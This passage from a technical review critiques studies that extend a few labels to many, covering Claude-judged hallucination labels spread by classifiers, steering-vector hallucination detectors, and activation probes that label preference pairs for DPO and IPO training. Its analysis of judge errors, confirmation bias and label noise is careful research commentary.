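All the scores so far measure agreement with Claude. The two students' labels, with a senior researcher settling their disagreements, matched Claude's on 879 of 1,000 answers. Of the 121 mismatches, 117 were answers that the humans accepted and Claude called hallucinated, and 4 were the reverse. Claude therefore labeled 11.3 percentage points more of the sample as hallucinated than the humans did. That gap seems too large to call Claude's labels "slightly pessimistic", as Ricco and colleagues do.

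Claude seems to have done even worse at recognizing correct answers. The paper reports that 15.7% of the 1,000 answers were correct, but not whether this is the humans' count or Claude's. It is probably Claude's, because the two students agreed on 94% of the answers they had both read, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.86. Those figures are consistent with the students accepting roughly 30% of the answers, but not with their accepting only 16%. If Claude accepted 157 answers, the humans accepted 157 − 4 + 117 = 270, and Claude recognized only 153 of these, or 57%.

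Ricco and colleagues sorted the 121 mismatches by cause:

| Cause | Answers |
|---|---|
| Right answer with additional information that nobody asked for | 40 |
| Claude apparently didn't know the true answer | 31 |
| Right answer with a minor inaccuracy | 27 |
| Unclear which year the question or answer refers to | 12 |
| Right answer that also repeats the question | 11 |

Many of these cases depend on what counts as a hallucination. One answer correctly names Justin Thomas as the winner of the 2022 PGA Championship in golf, but gets his score wrong and wrongly credits him with a US Open title. The humans accepted the answer, while Claude labelled it a hallucination. Claude's instructions counted any false claim as a hallucination, so Claude arguably applied the written definition more faithfully. An evaluator has to decide what counts as a hallucination before labelling any seeds, because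 propagation will extend whichever definition the seeds follow.

Gaps in Claude's knowledge are more dangerous, because they can make it mislabel every answer to a question. The BAFTA award for best film in 2020 went to *1917*, but Claude accepted *Parasite* as correct in every answer that Ricco and colleagues examined. Seeds labelled this way train the classifier to accept *Parasite* too. The test labels contain the same mistake, so the classifier's errors are counted as correct.

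The paper argues that Claude's strictness makes the results conservative, because if some answers in the hallucinated class are really correct, the true classes must be even further apart than the measured ones. This would hold if Claude's mistakes were random. But 51 of the 121 mismatches involve additional information or a repeated question, which an embedding can capture. Part of the measured separation could then be between short answers and padded ones, and relabelling the padded answers as correct could make the classes harder to separate.

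How well would the propagated labels match human ones? Ricco and colleagues didn't test this, but their figures set limits. Propagation matches Claude 87.2% of the time, and Claude matches the humans 87.9% of the time. With two classes, a propagated label is right by the humans' standard if both steps are right or both are wrong. If the errors at the two steps were independent, the share of matches would be

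0.872 × 0.879 + 0.128 × 0.121 = 0.78

The two kinds of error may well be correlated. If they never fell on the same answer, agreement would drop to 1 − 0.128 − 0.121, or about 75%. If they coincided as often as possible, propagation would correct nearly all of Claude's mistakes, and agreement would reach about 99%. Such correction is implausible when Claude makes the same mistake throughout a question, as with *Parasite*, because the classifier then learns the mistake. For comparison, if the humans did accept 27% of the sample, labeling every answer hallucinated would match them 73% of the time.

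A second judge provides little reassurance that Claude's labels are correct. Ricco and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label all 1,495 answers to one randomly chosen question and reported a "label correlation" of 82% with Claude, presumably the share of matching labels. The separation after projection was similar, at 4.70 with Gemini's labels and 4.81 with Claude's. The method can therefore find a direction that fits either judge's labels, but this doesn't show which judge is right. One question is also too few to generalize from.

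### When propagation saves anything

Labelling all 300,000 answers with Claude cost about $175. With propagation, Claude would still have to label 30 answers in each of the 2,000 sets, because the evaluator would not yet know which sets to drop. Those 60,000 labels would cost about $35. Propagation would therefore save about $140, but about one in six of the propagated labels in the usable sets would differ from Claude's. The saving is too small to justify that much disagreement in a project that also used several hundred hours of high-end computing to generate the answers.

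Having people label the seeds would avoid Claude's mistakes, but 780 hours of reading costs far more than $175. Every question in this experiment has a documented answer, so a much cheaper improvement would be to have one person look up all 200, which would take a few hours. Claude could then compare each response with the right answer instead of relying on its memory, which should prevent most mistakes like the one about *Parasite*.

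The calculation changes if each label is expensive. If a judge had to search the web for every claim, at five cents per answer, labelling everything would cost $15,000 and labelling 60,000 seeds would cost $3,000. The same applies if no judge model is good enough and experts have to read every seed.

The share of answers that need labels shrinks as the number of answers per question grows. The classifier learns only from the seeds, so its accuracy shouldn't depend on how many unlabelled answers it classifies, provided that they come from the same model with the same settings. If an evaluator collects 10,000 answers to one question, 50 seeds are 0.5% of them. The learning curve suggests that the propagated labels would agree with whoever labelled the seeds about 86% of the time on average. To check this for a particular question, the evaluator would need an audit sample. Labelling 50 more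 answers would measure the accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. A realistic budget is therefore closer to 100 labels per question, half of them used only for checking.

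## Using unlabelled answers to train a hallucination detector

Ricco and colleagues' classifier learns only from seeds and needs new seeds for every question. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues train one detector for many different questions, starting with 32 or 64 labelled answers and later adding pseudo-labelled ones. The detector uses the activations of the model that wrote the answers, so the evaluator needs access to that model's internal states.

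### A vector that pulls the classes apart

The model first answers a question in the usual way. The question and answer then pass through the model a second time, and at one layer the detector adds the same vector to the activations at every position in the text:

h ← h + λv

Here h is the activations at one position, v is the added vector, and λ, which is 5 in the experiments, sets the strength of v. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, v has about 4,000 numbers. Training changes v but not the model's weights, so removing v restores the model's normal behaviour. The later layers process the shifted activations, and the detector uses the final layer's activations at the last position, rescaled to length 1 and written as r.

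Each class has a prototype, a vector of length 1 that represents its typical member. With μ_T for the truthful prototype and μ_H for the hallucinated one, the probability that an answer is truthful is

p = exp(κ μ_T·r) / (exp(κ μ_T·r) + exp(κ μ_H·r))

The product μ_T·r is the cosine similarity between the answer and the prototype, and κ, set to 10, controls how sharply the probability responds to it. An answer with a similarity of 0.6 to the truthful prototype and 0.4 to the hallucinated one gets p = 0.88. Training changes v to make the seeds' true classes more probable, and also moves each prototype a little towards the average of its class at every step.

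After 20 passes over the seeds, the detector calculates p for every unlabelled answer. An algorithm turns these probabilities into pseudo-labels, and a filter keeps the 128 most certain ones. The detector then trains for another 20 passes on the seeds and the selected answers together.

### Optimal transport with six answers

The pseudo-labels come from optimal transport, which finds the lowest-cost way to move goods from sources to destinations. Here the sources are the unlabelled answers and the destinations are the two classes. Each class has a fixed capacity, which Park and colleagues set to its proportion among the seeds. The cost of assigning an answer to a class is −log of the probability that the detector gives to that class, so more likely assignments have lower costs.

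Suppose that of six unlabelled answers, A to D are truthful and E and F are hallucinated. The third column shows log(p / (1 − p)), the penalty for calling an answer hallucinated minus the penalty for calling it truthful. The last three columns show the assignment with the lowest total penalty for different capacities, with T for truthful and H for hallucinated.

| Answer (true class) | p | Extra cost of H | 4 T, 2 H | 3 T, 3 H | 2 T, 4 H |
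|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (T) | 0.95 | 2.94 | T | T | T |
| B (T) | 0.90 | 2.20 | T | T | T |
| C (T) | 0.80 | 1.39 | T | T | H |
| D (T) | 0.70 | 0.85 | T | H | H |
| E (H) | 0.60 | 0.41 | H | H | H |
| F (H) | 0.20 | −1.39 | H | H | H |

A cut-off at 0.5 would wrongly label E truthful. With the correct capacities, the hallucinated class must have a second member, and E is the next best fit, so all six labels are right. If the proportions estimated from the seeds are equal, D is mislabelled, and if they are the reverse of the true proportions, both C and D are mislabelled.

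With only two classes, optimal transport therefore amounts to ranking the answers by p and moving the cut-off until the classes have the required sizes. Zhu and colleagues corrected the graph method's scores in a similar way.

The actual algorithm allows an answer to belong partly to each class. For two classes, its solution simplifies to

log(q / (1 − q)) = 20 × [log(p / (1 − p)) − t]

where q is the probability of "truthful" in the pseudo-label and t is the cut-off that gives the required proportions. The factor of 20 makes nearly all pseudo-labels extreme. With the correct capacities, E goes from a 60% probability of being truthful to about 1%.

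The filter then calculates an uncertainty for each answer, −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and keeps the answers with the lowest values. The uncertainty is high when the pseudo-label contradicts the detector's prediction. It is 0.91 for E and 0.05 for A. If the filter kept four of the six answers, it would keep A, B, C and F with either of the first two capacities, and A, B, E and F with the reversed capacities. All the kept answers have correct labels, so in this example the filter removes every error that the wrong proportions caused.

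Park and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their finding that wrong class proportions do little harm. They measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen truthful answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen hallucinated one. Guessing gives 50%. With Llama 3.1 8B, assuming equal proportions lowered AUROC from 84.2% to 83.2% on the TruthfulQA data set and from 85.8% to 84.0% on SciQ. In a harder test, they chose seeds whose class proportions were the reverse of the true ones, which lowered AUROC to 82.1% on TruthfulQA and 82.7% on SciQ.

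But AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a misplaced cut-off doesn't affect it. In the example with six answers, the ranking is the same in all three columns, but the number of wrong labels goes from none to two. An evaluator who used the transport labels for the whole collection would have to accept those errors.

The example also suggests that optimal transport contributes little to the training set, since most answers that pass the filter would get the same label from a simple cut-off at 0.5. The published ablations don't test such a cut-off.

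### How much the unlabelled answers add

The main experiments use four sets of short-answer questions. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, SciQ covers science, and TriviaQA and NQ Open cover general knowledge. Each model gave one answer per question. Park and colleagues kept a quarter of the questions for testing and 100 for validation, and drew the seeds and the unlabelled answers from the rest. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B.

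| | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 817 | 9,960 | 1,000 | 3,610 |
| Seeds | 32 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Trained on seeds alone (%) | 80.9 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 71.2 |
| Seeds and unlabelled answers (%) | 84.2 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 76.1 |
| All training answers labelled (%) | 85.5 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 78.0 |
| SAPLMA, all training answers labelled (%) | 78.2 | 83.7 | 77.3 | 62.8 |

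The unlabelled answers added 3 to 5 points, closing half to three quarters of the gap to full labelling. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the complete method came within 1.4 to 4.4 points of full labelling. SAPLMA, an earlier detector that trains a small neural network on the model's unmodified activations, scored lower than the new method in seven of the eight comparisons, even though it had all the labels.

Without the added vector, the prototypes alone scored between 50% and 57%, with or without unlabelled answers. Park and colleagues conclude that reshaping the activations is essential. This holds for their prototypes, but they didn't test an obvious alternative, a linear probe trained on the same 32 or 64 seeds. They report results for different numbers of seeds only in a chart, where eight seeds were too few, but 32 and 64 performed almost as well as full labelling.

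The method also needed more labels than the headline figure of 32. The researchers used the 100 labelled validation answers to choose settings, including the layer at which to add the vector, so the total was 132 on TruthfulQA and 164 on the other sets. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that two detectors trained only on labelled answers came close to their best scores on TruthfulQA with about 250 labels. The two experiments used different models, but they suggest that the method roughly halves the number of labels needed, a much smaller reduction than the figure of 32 implies.

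Larger models didn't generally give better results, although the paper claims an improvement. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 76.6% on TruthfulQA and 75.0% on SciQ, both well below the smaller version's scores. Qwen 2.5 14B scored higher than the 7B version on SciQ but not on TruthfulQA.

### Who decided which answers were truthful

The reference labels came from BLEURT, a neural network that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. An answer counted as truthful if its BLEURT score against the reference answer exceeded a threshold, such as 0.5. Park and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which compared each answer with the reference answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, AUROC fell from 84.2% to 75.1%. For the other three combinations of model and dataset, it changed by −4.2, −0.1 and +3.6 points. The method still beat the four other detectors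 in this test.

The BLEURT labels may be less reliable. In *FLaG*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared automatic labels with human labels on 100 answers from their experiments. BLEURT's labels matched the human ones for 65% of the answers, while those from a large Qwen 3 judge matched for 99%. The sample is small and the answers came from different models, but a detector trained and tested on BLEURT labels may partly learn to predict how closely an answer's wording matches a reference.

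### Confident mistakes

Suppose a false answer closely resembles the truthful seeds and gets p = 0.95. Its pseudo-label will be "truthful", and it will pass the filter because its uncertainty is only about 0.05. Further training then pulls it, and other false answers like it, closer to the truthful prototype. This is confirmation bias, in which a model trained on its own confident errors becomes more confident in them.

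Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that image classifiers overfitted to their own wrong pseudo-labels, an effect called confirmation bias. They reduced it by training on blends of images and including a minimum number of labelled images in every training batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that confirmation bias gets worse as labels become scarcer, and that most of the overfitting may happen early in training.

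*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) lists confidence filtering among the usual ways to reduce errors in pseudo-labels, and *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) uses a similar filter to select worked solutions for training. But such a filter can only remove errors that the detector is unsure about. Among the 128 selected answers, 4.7% of the pseudo-labels were wrong on TruthfulQA (about 6 answers) and 10.9% on TriviaQA (about 14).

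On TriviaQA, confidence was a poor predictor of whether a pseudo-label was correct. The error rate was 8.8% among the 64 most certain pseudo-labels and 13.0% in the largest selection that Park and colleagues tried. On TruthfulQA, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 18.2%.

Filtering pseudo-labels too strictly can make the detector worse. In the smallest selection from TriviaQA, every pseudo-label was correct, but the detector's AUROC was 78.3%, lower than the 80.8% it reached with seeds alone. The most certain answers are probably so similar to the seeds that they add little information, and they may make the training set less representative. With the largest selection, AUROC was 81.0%, about the same as with seeds alone. Most of the benefit therefore comes from selections of intermediate size, and an evaluator needs labelled answers to find the right size.

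Two features of the training procedure limit confirmation bias. It assigns pseudo-labels only once, so errors can't build up over rounds of relabelling. The seeds also stay in the training set, where they make up a fifth of the answers for TruthfulQA and a third for the other sets. Neither feature corrects wrong pseudo-labels that were assigned with high confidence.

Park and colleagues also flipped correct pseudo-labels on TruthfulQA to test the effect of errors. With a quarter of the pseudo-labels wrong, AUROC was 81.3%, slightly above the 80.9% for seeds alone. This suggests that scattered errors do little harm, but confirmation bias comes from errors that share a pattern the detector can learn. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) finds no study of how hallucination detectors cope with label noise from weak supervision, and calls for benchmarks in which the noise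 depends on the answer.

### Training without seeds, and later tests

*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024), an earlier detector, used no labelled answers for training. It calculated the directions along which a model's activations vary most across its answers, treated answers far from the average along these directions as hallucinated, and trained a classifier on these noisy labels. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 78.6% on TruthfulQA, compared with 81.0% for one trained on true labels. *HaloScope* still used 100 labelled answers to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. The method also assumes that hallucinations are the unusual answers, which is doubtful for a collection like that of Ricco and colleagues, where most answers are wrong.

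HaloScope did much worse in a later comparison. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors under the same conditions, with reference labels from GPT-4o-mini. On question answering, HaloScope's average AUROC was between 57% and 61% for the four models, while SAPLMA, which was trained on labelled data, scored between 74% and 81%. One of HaloScope's creators also worked on this benchmark, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain its low scores.

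The steering-vector method has also done less well in later tests. Ye and colleagues trained it with all the labels and got an average AUROC of 66.5% for a Llama 3 model and 63.7% for a Qwen 2.5 model, whereas a plain linear probe reached 71.3% and 68.0%. They used instruction-tuned models and labels from a judge model, so their results aren't directly comparable with the original ones. The method is also sensitive to the choice of layer, which its creators tuned separately for each data set. Still, it evidently doesn't outperform simple probes in every set-up. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) also uses the method as a baseline and reports average scores of 71% to 74% across four models.

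Ye and colleagues use unlabelled answers differently. Their detector sorts answers into groups that may reflect different kinds of error, takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group, and learns to keep the high scorers above the low ones. This avoids fixed pseudo-labels, though the detector still learns from its own ranking. With a fifth of the training answers labelled, it averaged 72.4% and 70.2% on the two models, compared with 76.3% and 73.6% with all of them labelled. A fifth is about 100 answers on TruthfulQA and far more on larger data sets.

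A detector that works on new questions would also save labels. Park and colleagues trained their detector on TruthfulQA and applied it to TriviaQA, where its AUROC was 79.8%, only a point below the result with 64 TriviaQA seeds and no unlabelled answers. But both data sets consist of short factual questions, and BLEURT labelled the answers to both. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) is more pessimistic about detectors that use internal states. It recommends tuning every detector on one data set, testing it on another, and comparing it with simple linear probes.

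An evaluator who needs labels also has to choose a cut-off for the scores. *TPA* (2025) tested the steering-vector method on answers that a Mistral model wrote from supplied documents. The detector ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 79.7%, but its recall was only 55%. If recall refers to hallucinated answers, as is usual for this task, the detector missed nearly half of them at the cut-off used.

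## Extending 500 preference judgements to 50,000 pairs of answers

People can reasonably disagree about which of two answers is better, unlike whether a factual answer is right. Galatolo and Beloucif train a linear probe on up to 500 such judgements from a particular group of people, use it to label about 50,000 more pairs, and then train a language model on those labels. Many of the labels are wrong, so the experiment mainly tests how useful a large number of poor labels is.

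### From activations to a trained model

For each marked pair, the model processes the prompt twice, once with the preferred answer and once with the rejected one. The probe reads the activations at the last token, from three layers near the middle of the network. Call them h⁺ for the preferred answer and h⁻ for the rejected one. The probe turns activations into a score between 0 and 1,

f(h) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

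and training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimize

L = −Σ [log f(h⁺) + log(1 − f(h⁻))]

A preferred answer that scores 0.8 adds 0.22 to this loss, and one that scores 0.3 adds 1.20.

To label a new pair, the probe scores both answers and marks the higher-scoring one as preferred. If the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, it marks the first, although it would have classified each answer as "preferred" on its own. Comparing two answers is easier than classifying one. Galatolo and Beloucif found that accuracy was 5 to 15 points lower on single answers. Safety evaluators usually have to label single answers. Galatolo and Beloucif kept every pair, because discarding the uncertain ones hardly improved the labels.

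The last step is preference training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones without using reinforcement learning. Identity preference optimization (IPO) does the same but aims for a fixed gap between the two, because DPO can push a model towards always giving the same answer, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains. Let m be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus the same amount for the rejected answer. The losses for one pair are then

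DPO: −log σ(βm)  IPO: (m − 1/(2β))²

With the β = 0.1 used in these experiments, the IPO loss is lowest at m = 5, while the DPO loss always falls a little as m increases.

Other methods produce the labels during preference training. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025), for instance, presents a method that learns a reward threshold from a few labelled pairs, uses it to label single answers, and gradually shifts training towards those answers.

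### How often the probe is right

Galatolo and Beloucif used three public data sets in place of a real group's judgements. HH-RLHF contains conversations in which crowdworkers hired by Anthropic chose between two replies. In Nectar and UltraFeedback, the judgements came from OpenAI's GPT-4. The table compares the probe, trained on 500 pairs, with the same model prompted to act as a judge. The probe figures are for the pretrained versions of the models.

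| Accuracy (%), judge / probe | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 49.6 / 57.7 | 49.8 / 75.3 | 50.2 / 62.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.7 / 61.5 | 66.7 / 79.0 | 54.4 / 60.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.2 / 58.2 | 85.0 / 77.7 | 63.4 / 62.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.2 / not reported | 89.9 / not reported | 71.2 / not reported |

The smallest model can't judge at all, but a probe can extract a useful signal from its activations. Automatically optimizing the judge's prompt changed its accuracy by at most 0.2 points. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge* (2025) reported that probes consistently outperform prompted judges, but here the advantage disappears as the judge gets larger, except on HH-RLHF. On Nectar, Gemma 3 4B was more accurate as a judge than its own probe, and Qwen 3 14B was more accurate still, although accuracy on Nectar only measures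 agreement with GPT-4. A small classifier fine-tuned on the same 500 Nectar pairs also beat the probe for Qwen 3 0.6B, by 85.5% to 75.3%, but did worse on the other two data sets.

A predictor can match the HH-RLHF labels more than 63% of the time, although Galatolo and Beloucif cite 63% agreement between human annotators to argue that the probe is close to the limit. That figure comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and is the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers on about 320 pairs. If both groups are equally reliable and make independent mistakes about a shared preference, 63% agreement means that each is right about 75% of the time, because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. A perfect predictor of the shared preference would then match the crowdworkers' labels about 75% of the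 time. Anthropic's own preference models, which had far more training data, reached 67% to 74% on different parts of the data.

More labels don't seem to help a linear probe much, however. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained one on 32,000 HH-RLHF pairs, using a different small model, and got 61.5% accuracy. A small nonlinear network reached 64.9% on the same pairs. An earlier version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% for another classifier, but that classifier had mostly learned to pick whichever answer came first, and the preferred answer always came first in the test. Galatolo and Beloucif's probe scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect its scores.

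One of their statistics makes the two classes look much further apart than they are. They report that the centers of the preferred and rejected answers are at least 2.6 standard deviations apart on every data set, measured over all dimensions. If the probe's scores were normally distributed with that separation, the probe would rank about 97% of pairs correctly. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a separation of only about 0.36 standard deviations.

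### What the propagated labels are worth

In the fairest comparison, both models rely on the same 500 judgements from HH-RLHF. One trains with DPO on those 500 pairs, and the other trains on 50,000 pairs that the probe labelled. A judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, then compares their answers to 500 prompts. The first column of the table shows the results. The other columns show what happens when the model trained without probe labels gets more of the original labels. The remaining comparisons were ties.

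| Wins / losses (%) for the model trained on propagated labels, by number of original labels on the other side | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.0 / 28.6 | 47.4 / 41.4 | 35.4 / 56.4 | 36.2 / 57.4 | 31.6 / 65.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.0 / 37.6 | 32.8 / 39.2 | 29.8 / 56.2 | 26.2 / 65.6 | 24.0 / 67.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2 / 30.2 | 39.8 / 33.8 | 33.4 / 51.0 | 26.7 / 62.3 | 33.6 / 60.6 |
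| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8 / 30.4 | 36.4 / 30.4 | 29.8 / 42.8 | 27.0 / 59.0 | 25.9 / 62.7 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 27.6 / 30.4 | 29.4 / 27.2 | 15.2 / 47.4 | 13.0 / 59.8 | 17.0 / 63.0 |

With 500 prompts, a gap of less than about 7 points could easily be chance, so propagation clearly helped only two of the five models, Qwen 3 14B and Llama 3.2 3B, and made no measurable difference to the others. Propagation did about as well as 1,000 original labels, but worse than 2,500 for every model. Galatolo and Beloucif put the crossover between those two numbers. Someone with the budget for 2,500 judgements would do better to collect them and skip the probe, at least for DPO on this data.

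They also varied the number of labels used to train the probe from 10 to 1,000 and compared the resulting models with the starting checkpoint, which had only basic training in following instructions. Results began to improve after about 100 labels. The combined share of wins and ties was about 77% with 250 labels and 81% with 500, and it rose only slightly after that. These figures are hard to interpret because they include ties, and a model identical to the checkpoint would tie every time and score 100%.

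A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, gives a similar crossover. Suppose that the probe's errors were random flips and its accuracy were a. Right and wrong labels partly cancel out, which shrinks the average signal to 2a − 1 of its full strength. Because the noise in an average of N labels falls with √N, N such labels are worth about

(2a − 1)² N

correct ones. At 60% accuracy, 50,000 labels would be worth 0.2² × 50,000 = 2,000. At 57.7%, the figure for Qwen 3 0.6B, they would be worth about 1,200, and at 75% they would be worth 12,500. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, provide a formal basis for this. For a version of DPO that corrects for a known rate of random flips ε, they prove an error bound proportional to (1/(1 − 2ε))·√(d/n), where n is the number of pairs and d is the number of parameters. With ε = 1 − a, this equals the bound for (2a − 1)²n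 clean pairs. It is an upper bound for a simplified model, so it supports the form of the calculation more than the exact numbers.

### Why the errors aren't random

The calculation also shows that the probe's errors can't be random flips. If they were, labelling 500,000 pairs would give as much information as 20,000 correct labels, and labelling more pairs would keep adding information without more human judgements. But the probe's weights determine every propagated label, and they come entirely from the 500 seeds. With enough pairs, the language model learns the probe's rule, including its mistakes.

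Galatolo and Beloucif checked the errors by hand and found that most of those on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback occurred in pairs of similar length, while on Nectar the two answers tended to differ in length. If the lengths in a data set are unbalanced, they suggest training the probe on answers of similar length. A probe that favours long answers will mislabel pairs in which people preferred the short one, and a model trained on those labels will learn to write needlessly long answers.

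A simulation by Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, shows how much worse such errors can be. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels, either at random or depending on a feature unrelated to the true preference, and measured the angle between the direction that DPO learned and the true one. With correct labels, the angle was about 9 degrees. Random flips increased it to 22 degrees and feature-dependent flips to 34. Correcting for the overall error rate barely changed either angle, because it treats all pairs alike.

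### Does IPO tolerate wrong labels?

Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO is robust to wrong labels, while DPO needs label smoothing, which treats every label as only probably correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common explanation, that IPO's fixed target limits the influence of a mislabelled pair. The formulas support this only in part. The slope of IPO's loss falls to zero when m reaches the target of 5, but it grows with the distance from that target. If the model has learned m = 5 for a pair and the label is then reversed, m becomes −5 and the slope is 20, twice as steep as at the start of training. With DPO, the slope never exceeds β, which is 0.1.

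A baseline trained on random labels provides a cleaner test. Both models are trained on the same pairs of answers and differ only in the labels, so the model whose labels are 60% to 79% correct should win. The table gives the results for IPO against this baseline and against models trained on the original labels.

| Wins / losses (%) for IPO with propagated labels | Nectar, against original | Nectar, against random | UltraFeedback, against original | UltraFeedback, against random |
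|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 25.8 / 33.2 | 7.6 / 84.8 | 36.6 / 47.6 | 12.6 / 79.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.8 / 62.6 | 16.8 / 69.0 | 17.2 / 76.8 | 14.0 / 77.6 |
| Llama 3B | 14.8 / 9.6 | 8.6 / 85.8 | 1.0 / 26.0 | 1.8 / 91.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.6 / 0.8 | 12.2 / 69.4 | 55.8 / 10.2 | 5.2 / 80.2 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 40.6 / 9.4 | 16.4 / 50.2 | 57.2 / 24.2 | 29.0 / 45.6 |

With IPO, random labels beat propagated labels in all ten comparisons outside HH-RLHF, mostly by a wide margin. On HH-RLHF, propagated labels won for three models and lost for Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Propagated labels therefore won in only 3 of the 15 combinations of model and data set. With DPO, supposedly the more fragile method, they won in 13, though often by only a few points.

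For Llama 3.2 1B, the judge preferred models trained on random labels to models trained on propagated labels, and preferred those to models trained on the original labels, so the models got worse as the labels got better. These results suggest that IPO damaged the models' writing at these settings. Better labels would then do more damage because they push more consistently in one direction. For a group of similar pairs with a share a of correct labels, IPO's average target is 5(2a − 1), which is 5 with perfect labels, 2.5 with labels that are 75% correct, and 0 with random labels. A target of 0 should leave the model close to where it started.

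Other results are consistent with this explanation. The two models that lost to random labels on HH-RLHF also lost to their starting checkpoints. On Nectar, Llama 3B trained on propagated labels tied with the version trained on original labels on 75.6% of prompts, and the only comparably high tie rate on HH-RLHF came from a run in which Galatolo and Beloucif noticed degenerate text. They used the same learning rate for all training methods, so a lower one for IPO might have changed the outcome. They didn't compare the random-label models with the starting checkpoints, which would help test the explanation. If it is right, models trained on propagated labels may have beaten those trained on 50,000 original labels only because the propagated labels did less harm.

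The evidence for label smoothing is also weaker than it looks. For Qwen 3 0.6B on HH-RLHF, strong smoothing raised DPO's share of wins and ties against original labels from 37.0% to 67.2%. Most of this gain came from ties, which rose from 20.0% to 42.6%, while wins rose from 17.0% to 24.6%. In Luo and colleagues' own test on a small Qwen model with UltraFeedback labels, DPO's win rate against clean-label training was 45.9% when 10% of labels were flipped at random and 34.5% when 30% were. With smoothing matched to the flip rate, these win rates were lower, at 43.9% and 29.9%.

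### What the win rate measures

The results on HH-RLHF suggest that most of the improvement over the starting checkpoint didn't depend on correct labels, although win rates aren't always transitive across three models. Qwen 3 14B trained with DPO on propagated labels beat its checkpoint by 71.1% to 19.1%, but it beat the model trained on random labels by only 47.6% to 42.6%. The other four models beat their checkpoints by 10 to 15 points, while their results against random-label models ranged from a 3-point deficit to a 7-point lead. Training on 50,000 pairs of longer or more fluent answers could make a model more appealing to the judge, whichever answer each label favours.

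The judge is an even bigger problem. Galatolo and Beloucif argue that language models can't reliably judge some groups' preferences, yet they use one to measure success. Qwen 3 14B did no better than guessing on HH-RLHF, and the judge that scored the trained models, Qwen 2.5 14B, is an older model of the same size and family. If it is no more accurate on this data, its verdicts can't show whether a model has learned the crowdworkers' preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif acknowledge this tension among the limitations of their work.

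They also ran a small human evaluation, in which four people recruited on campus judged 250 pairs of answers to HH-RLHF prompts, about 40 pairs for each of six comparisons.

| Wins / losses (%) for propagated labels | Against original, humans | Against original, judge | Against random, humans | Against random, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, DPO | 21.7 / 60.9 | 24.0 / 67.0 | 42.0 / 28.0 | 36.0 / 32.8 |
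| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | 20.9 / 65.1 | 33.6 / 60.6 | 28.1 / 28.1 | 39.2 / 32.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IPO | 76.2 / 19.0 | 34.4 / 44.8 | 52.6 / 26.3 | 28.2 / 53.8 |

The paper says that humans and the judge agree on the direction of all six results. They do for DPO against original labels, but humans saw a tie between propagated and random labels for Llama 3.2 3B with DPO, and they reversed both of the judge's verdicts on IPO. The human result for IPO against original labels is too lopsided to be chance, even with about 40 pairs. It is the best evidence in IPO's favour, although it covers one model on one data set and doesn't rule out that original labels harmed the competing model. The disagreement also makes the judge a less reliable measure of what people prefer, which weakens the case both for and against IPO.

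### Less common preferences in aligned models

If training on mainstream preferences makes a model less able to represent other people's preferences, probes should work best on models that haven't had this training. Galatolo and Beloucif looked for this loss using PRISM, a collection of judgements, many about controversial topics, from 1,500 people in many countries. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so Galatolo and Beloucif could group the conversations by location and age.

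In pretrained models, the preferred and rejected answers had clearly different centers, as on the standard data sets. In the aligned versions, which had gone through instruction and preference training, the difference was much smaller or absent. On the standard data sets, alignment instead moved the centers up to 40% further apart. Galatolo and Beloucif say that alignment "erases" the signal for less common preferences and makes aligned models unsuitable as judges for the groups that hold them.

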